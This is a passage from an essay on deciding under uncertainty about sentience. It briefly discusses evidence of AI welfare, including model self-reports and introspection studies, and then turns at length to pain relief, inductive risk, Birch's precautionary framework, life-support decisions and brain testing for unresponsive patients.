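Language models can also write fluently about feelings. Developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of pain and fear. A model can therefore produce a convincing "I am afraid" whether or not it has any feelings.

Long and colleagues explain why behaviour is better evidence about welfare in animals than in AI systems. If a dog and a person both nurse an injured leg, they probably do so because of similar processes that evolved for similar reasons. We can't assume this about a system that developers have designed to imitate people. A model's denial that it has feelings isn't much better evidence, since its developer may have trained it to deny them.

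Long and colleagues propose relying more on how a system works than on what it says. An assessor would ask which capacities are enough to make something a moral patient, which features produce those capacities, what would count as evidence of those features, and which systems show it. At each step, the assessor would give probabilities and consider several theories. For example, the authors think it reasonable to put the chance that sentience is enough at 90%, the chance that some kind of computation is enough for sentience at 50%, and the chance that AI systems will soon perform that computation at 50%. If these are independent, the result is

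0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%.

Scientists developed their theories of consciousness largely by studying people who could report their experiences. Applying those theories to a computer involves the same leap as applying Putnam's brain-wave code to a species that has never shown any behavior. Long and colleagues admit that the assessments can be no better than the theories behind them. The calculation combines uncertain estimates but doesn't make any of them more reliable.

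They also think researchers might make self-reports more useful by training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, then checking whether the models' other reports are consistent. In a 2025 study at the AI company Anthropic, Jack Lindsey inserted patterns representing particular concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that some reports do depend on a model's internal state. Such dependence is closer to access consciousness than to feeling, because a system could detect a pattern without experiencing anything.

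In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems may have welfare even without phenomenal consciousness. They discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a stored memory and a way of making plans. In one simulated town, each agent recorded what it observed, retrieved the records that seemed important and used them to plan its day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do. On many theories, a state that guides behaviour in this way is a desire. If welfare consists in satisfying desires, holding the party would make the agent better off.

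Memory matters to this argument because it lets a goal last and shape what the agent does over time. But a lasting record is different from an experience that matters to someone. Clive Wearing couldn't remember what he had felt a few minutes earlier, yet a burn would have been bad for him while it hurt. The agent could keep a perfect record of a failed party without minding the failure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that most theories of desire don't require feelings, so anyone who accepts such a theory along with a desire theory of welfare has to explain why the agent's desires don't count. One explanation is that a desire matters to welfare only if its owner can mind when it is frustrated. A hungry cow probably can, even if it forgets its hunger by tomorrow, but nobody has shown that the agent can.

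## How to act when the evidence does not settle the question

A nurse about to change an unresponsive patient's dressing can't wait for scientists to agree on what consciousness is. She and the doctor have to decide now whether to give a painkiller, and giving nothing is also a decision. A realistic chance that the patient can feel pain may be enough reason to give one, even if they don't believe the patient can feel it. It is harder to say how large the chance must be and who should decide.

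### Weighing the chance of pain against the cost of relief

The simplest rule compares expected values. Let *p* be the probability that the patient can feel pain, *H* the harm that the drug would prevent if she can, and *C* the cost of giving it. The drug is worth giving when

*p* × *H* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose changing a patient's dressing takes 30 minutes and would hurt at 7 out of 10 if she can feel it. Multiplying the rating by the minutes gives 210 points of pain, and a painkiller would remove two thirds of that, or 140 points. Suppose also that the drug's side effects, such as constipation and a very small risk to her breathing, are as bad as 3 points of pain. The drug is worth giving if the chance that she feels pain is more than 3/140, or about 2%. A doctor who thinks the chance is only 10% should still give it, because it prevents 14 points of expected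 pain.

These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change quite a lot. If the drug did five times as much harm, an 11% chance of pain would still be enough to justify giving it. The conclusion could change for a frail patient whose breathing might stop. If the harm were 100 points, the chance of pain would have to be over 71%, and the doctor should look for a safer drug.

Doctors who operated on newborns without strong anaesthetics often thought that *C* was high. The later trials suggested that it was below zero, since the babies did better with the drugs. When *C* is below zero, protection is worthwhile however small *p* is. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) reports that some anaesthetists reason this way about surgery on fetuses. A fetus's stress response can set off early labour, and a sudden movement can disrupt the operation, so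 anaesthetists have good reason to anaesthetise the fetus even if it feels nothing.

Telling an unresponsive patient what is about to happen is a protection that takes only a few seconds, and even a small chance that she can hear justifies it. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation at 26. When she could communicate again, she reported that nobody had told her about her feeding tube, and that she had wondered why she didn't eat. Staff had also suctioned her mouth, which frightened her, and she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

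### How much evidence to demand

If a 2% chance of pain is enough to justify the drug, a doctor who withholds it should be about 98% sure that the patient feels nothing. How sure we should be depends on the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, and Richard Rudner made it well known in the 1950s. He pointed out that we should want much stronger evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

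The bioethicist L. Syd M Johnson applied this to brain-injured patients in *Inference and Inductive Risk in Disorders of Consciousness* (2016), and later stated two principles in the chapter *Inference and Inductive Risk*.

- **The ethical stakes should limit how far we go beyond the evidence.** Treating a patient as unable to feel could leave her in pain for years if it is a mistake. Treating her as able to feel might only waste some painkillers. So the first conclusion needs much better evidence than the second.
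- **Our uncertainty should limit the ethical risks we take.** If doctors know very little about a patient's prospects, they should avoid steps they can't undo.

Doctors can act cautiously without believing whatever seems kindest, as long as they keep the probability that a patient is in pain separate from the decision about what to do. A doctor can tell a family that the patient is probably not in pain and still give a painkiller. But she would mislead them if she treated her caution as evidence that the patient was suffering.

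### Birch's sentience candidates

The calculation for the dressing needed a value for *p*, and scientists who hold different theories of consciousness would give very different values. Birch tries to help people agree on what to do without agreeing on the number. He calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions.

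Some scientists think sentience requires parts of the cortex that only primates have, and others think the midbrain is enough. Birch counts both views, and several between them, as realistic because some evidence supports each of them. He excludes the view that sentience requires language, since people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. He also excludes the view that a spinal cord could be sentient without a brainstem. So a patient with a working midbrain is a candidate for sentience even if her cortex is badly damaged, but a patient who is brain dead is not. Birch calls a being an *investigation priority* if the evidence is too thin to make it a candidate, more research could plausibly change that, and human activity puts it at risk. His examples include spiders and nematode worms.

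Birch bases the duty of precaution on the principle that we shouldn't cause gratuitous suffering. He thinks all the major religions and reasonable ethical theories accept this principle. Suffering is gratuitous if nobody could defend the activity that causes it, or if the people responsible didn't take proportionate steps to prevent it. Anyone whose decisions put a sentience candidate at risk must therefore consider what precautions would be proportionate. A surgeon who doubts that a patient can feel anything still has this duty, just as a driver who doubts that anyone is on the road still has to check.

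Birch doesn't want experts to decide what is proportionate. They can estimate how much a precaution would reduce a risk, but he thinks they have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable or how to compare very different harms. He proposes panels of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens, who would hear evidence together and discuss it in groups of 10 to 25. They would ask four questions about each precaution:

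1. Is it compatible with society's basic values?
2. Does it reduce the risk enough?
3. Does it impose any costs beyond those reasonably necessary to do that?
4. Is it consistent with how we treat other risks?

A panel could add members to speak for those who can't attend, such as relatives of unresponsive patients and people who have recovered.

Birch allows experts to give the panel a cost-benefit analysis, so expected values can still inform the decision. His framework guarantees that someone will consider the patient's interests, but its main weakness is that a panel may still conclude that the proportionate response is to do nothing. Panels also can't meet before every change of dressing, so they would have to set general rules.

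One rule Birch proposes for consideration is "assume sentient". If a groan or grimace would count as a sign of pain in a conscious patient, staff should treat it as one in any patient with a disorder of consciousness. The 2020 guidelines of Britain's Royal College of Physicians say much the same, but add "at least until there is clear evidence to the contrary". Birch objects that nobody knows what such evidence would look like. A rule that depends on signs also doesn't help a patient who can't produce any. In Birch's broader version, doctors making any important decision should assume that the patient may have good and bad experiences. This would cover a motionless patient whose dressing needs changing.

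### Why precaution doesn't settle whether to continue life support

Pain relief is an easy case because it helps the patient if she can feel pain and usually does little harm if she can't. Deciding whether to keep her alive is harder because awareness could make her life either good or bad for her. *The ethical relevance of the unconscious* points out that people might favour withdrawing treatment because the patient may have bad experiences, or oppose it because she may have good ones.

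Some invented numbers show why learning that she is aware may not help. Let *p* now be the probability that she is aware, and *q* the probability that her life would be good for her if she is. Suppose that a good life would be worth 40 points to her over the coming years and a bad one −60, and that if she is permanently unaware, living longer is worth nothing to her. Then

expected value of continued life = *p* × [40*q* − 60(1 − *q*)].

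| Chance that she is aware | If aware, 70% chance of a good life | If aware, 50% chance of a good life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | +2 | −2 |
| 80% | +8 | −8 |

Raising the chance of awareness from 20% to 80% makes the decision four times as important to her, but it doesn't change whether the decision would help or harm her, which depends on what her life would be like. Johnson and Lazaridis (2018) similarly argue in *The Sources of Uncertainty in Disorders of Consciousness* that more accurate diagnosis and prognosis won't settle such decisions by themselves, because people also have to consider the patient's values.

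A brain test can still affect the decision indirectly. Patients who follow commands covertly soon after an injury are more likely to regain some independence, so a positive result may raise *q* as well as *p*.

The way the patient would die also matters. Birch explains that in the UK and many other countries, doctors can end such a patient's life only by withdrawing treatment. If she can breathe unaided, this usually means stopping food and fluids, and she may take two or three weeks to die. Doctors are supposed to keep her comfortable, but they may increase the sedatives too slowly because they fear prosecution for giving an overdose. Relatives told the researchers Celia and Jenny Kitzinger that they couldn't put a patient through such a death, even when they thought the patient wouldn't want to go on living.

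Their reluctance can make sense even if the patient's life is bad for her. In the bottom right cell of the table, continued life has an expected value of −8. If dying slowly while aware has a value of −15 for her, withdrawing treatment has an expected value of 0.8 × −15 = −12, which is worse. If heavy sedation changed the −15 to −2, the expected value would be −1.6, and withdrawal would be better for her. Birch proposes that doctors should at least face no punishment for giving large doses of sedatives or painkillers once they and the family have decided to stop food and fluids.

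He thinks a more humane way to die would also save lives. In the first days after an injury, many patients need a ventilator and would die quickly if doctors removed it. Families may feel they have to decide then, because such a quick death may not be possible later. Birch cites a Canadian study of deaths in intensive care after brain injury, in which about 70% followed a decision to withdraw treatment, and around half of these came within three days. Some of these patients might have recovered well, but when a gloomy prognosis leads to an early death, nobody can find out whether it was wrong. Under Johnson's second principle, doctors should wait, because they can withdraw treatment later but can't reverse a death. Waiting may prolong a patient's suffering, so it is easier to defend when she is getting generous pain relief.

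### Tiny probabilities and limited resources

If a small chance of suffering is a reason for protection, even a minute chance might seem to require almost anything. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that wheat plants suffer when farmers harvest them. Harvesting a trillion plants would then cause as much expected suffering as harvesting a million plants that certainly suffered, and we might have to give up bread. Someone could always make the problem worse by imagining more victims or greater pain.

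Birch replies that a theory should affect practical decisions only if there is evidence for it. Countless possible theories of sentience have almost no evidence for them, and their practical implications conflict. For instance, plants might suffer at harvest, or they might suffer more if farmers left them to wither. Requiring evidence is sensible, but expected-value reasoning doesn't itself supply a cut-off, and wherever we put one, a being just below it may get no protection. Making some of those beings investigation priorities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The objection has little force for unresponsive patients, because in the largest study, one in four patients with no visible response to commands followed them in a brain test. The chance that such a patient is aware is therefore far above one in a million.

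Another objection is that caring for beings that may feel nothing takes resources from others who certainly need them. Suppose a physiotherapist has one free hour. A conscious patient with stiff limbs would gain 50 points of relief from it. An unresponsive patient would gain 80 points if she can feel, and the chance of that is 40%, so her expected gain is 32. The physiotherapist should treat the conscious patient. Here the rule gives the answer the objector wants, because it takes into account what the same hour could do for someone else. But if the chance were 80%, the unresponsive patient's expected gain would be 64 points, and she should have the hour even though her needs are less certain. The objection is most serious for expensive help, such as repeated brain scans, and is no reason to withhold a cheap painkiller or an explanation.

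Precaution can also prolong suffering, as when doctors keep a patient alive "to be safe" and she spends years in pain. Birch can reply that assuming she may be sentient is meant to guard against suffering, and doesn't imply that she should live as long as possible. Someone who continues treatment to be safe guards against the loss of a good life but ignores the risk of a terrible one. In the hardest cases, though, someone still has to judge whether the patient's life is good for her, or whether she would want it to continue.

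### Who should speak for the patient

*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham, 2020) describes an imaginary patient called Frieda, a 32-year-old hit by a car while cycling. Two months later, she shows no awareness at the bedside, but her brain responds to her name in a way that tends to predict recovery. Her husband remembers how she felt about her grandmother's long disability and thinks she wouldn't want to live like this. Her parents and sister think she could have an acceptable life with the right support.

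In most legal systems, the person deciding for someone like Frieda should first follow any advance directive. If there isn't one, they should make a *substituted judgement*, which means working out what she would have chosen if she were able to. If they can't do that, they should act in her *best interests*, judged by what a reasonable person would generally want, such as less suffering and more physical ability. Frieda's husband is making a substituted judgement, while her parents' argument is closer to a best-interests one.

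Courts have found it hard to rely on what families remember. Johnson (2021), in *The Ethics of Uncertainty*, discusses two minimally conscious patients, Robert Wendland and an Englishwoman known as M. In 2001 California's Supreme Court held that Wendland's wife couldn't have his feeding tube removed without clear and convincing evidence that he would have wanted this or that it was best for him. In 2011 an English judge refused to let doctors stop feeding M, although her family said she wouldn't have wanted to live like that. Johnson thinks that in such cases we should argue less about whether the patient is still a person and pay more attention to uncertainty, autonomy and justice.

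Substituted judgements are often wrong. Graham reports that in studies using hypothetical situations, people's chosen representatives correctly predict what treatment they would want about 68% of the time. But he thinks covertly aware patients raise a deeper problem. The usual reason for following someone's past values is that she can no longer form new ones, as may be true in advanced dementia. A covertly aware patient who can answer questions or follow a film may still have a sense of who she is and what matters to her. If her values have changed since the injury, following the old ones doesn't respect her autonomy.

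There is some reason to think that such values change. In one survey that Graham cites, 36% of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they had locked-in syndrome, and 39% were unsure. Yet many people with the condition say they are happy. Graham finds that when they explain what makes life good or bad, they mostly talk about everyday things, such as whether a carer is gentle or whether anyone understands them. He concludes that those deciding for a covertly aware patient should give more weight to how she is likely to experience her life now than to what she once wanted. He thinks they should consider her personality, how well she copes with setbacks and how much support her family can give, without starting from a presumption for or against prolonging her life.

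Graham gives good reasons to doubt that a patient's past wishes still apply, but they don't show that daily experience matters more to her than her values. One of his examples is Tony Nicklinson, who had locked-in syndrome and went to court for the right to die. Nicklinson called his life "demeaning" and "undignified" as well as miserable, which sounds like a judgement about his whole life. Relatives may also be no better at guessing what a silent patient feels than at guessing what she would choose. And her past wishes are some evidence of how she feels now, as Graham accepts. A woman who always hated depending on others may well still hate it. Her past wishes seem most useful as this kind of evidence, and relatives should weigh them alongside anything they can learn about her present state. If she can answer questions in a scanner, researchers should ask her how she is, even if doctors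 can't be sure she is able to decide about treatment.

### What the guidelines say about brain tests

In 2018 the American Academy of Neurology updated its guidelines for disorders of consciousness. According to Graham, they support using several kinds of test, including functional brain imaging, when repeated bedside examinations leave it unclear whether a patient is aware, or when something else could be distorting the diagnosis. The European Academy of Neurology went further in 2020. Birch reports that it recommends imaging and EEG "whenever feasible" and says the diagnosis should reflect the highest level of consciousness that any examination or test indicates.

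The European rule makes doctors less likely to miss awareness, but it also produces more false alarms. If three independent tests each wrongly detect awareness in 5% of unaware patients, about 14% of those patients will have at least one positive result. By Johnson's first principle, these false alarms are acceptable when a positive result leads to better pain relief. Relatives deciding about life support should be more cautious about treating a single positive result as proof of awareness.

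Families can only be cautious if someone tells them how strong the evidence is. In a 2019 EEG study, Jan Claassen and colleagues found signs of command following in 16 of 104 patients, but thought that about five of the 16 had probably passed by luck. In a 2023 article, Birch suggested that doctors should stop telling families only whether a patient responded. Instead, they should combine the strength of the test result with a starting probability centred on the patient, and report the answer in words with fixed meanings, so that "likely" always refers to the same range of probabilities. A reply, *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, argues that the patient's values should guide what people do about the evidence, not how they gather it. Otherwise relatives would have to guess the patient's values before doctors could report a result. The reply seems right, because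 a family that knows the probability can still apply the patient's values afterwards.

Hawkins wrote in 2026 that several professional societies now recommend routine testing, but many patients have had no access to it. In 2020 Graham knew of only a handful of research institutions worldwide that used functional imaging to look for covert awareness, and in 2024 Birch wrote that no such technique was yet in widespread clinical use. Imaging also requires moving the patient to a scanner, which can be unsafe in intensive care. Staff can bring EEG equipment to the bedside, so EEG is more likely than imaging to reach ordinary hospitals.
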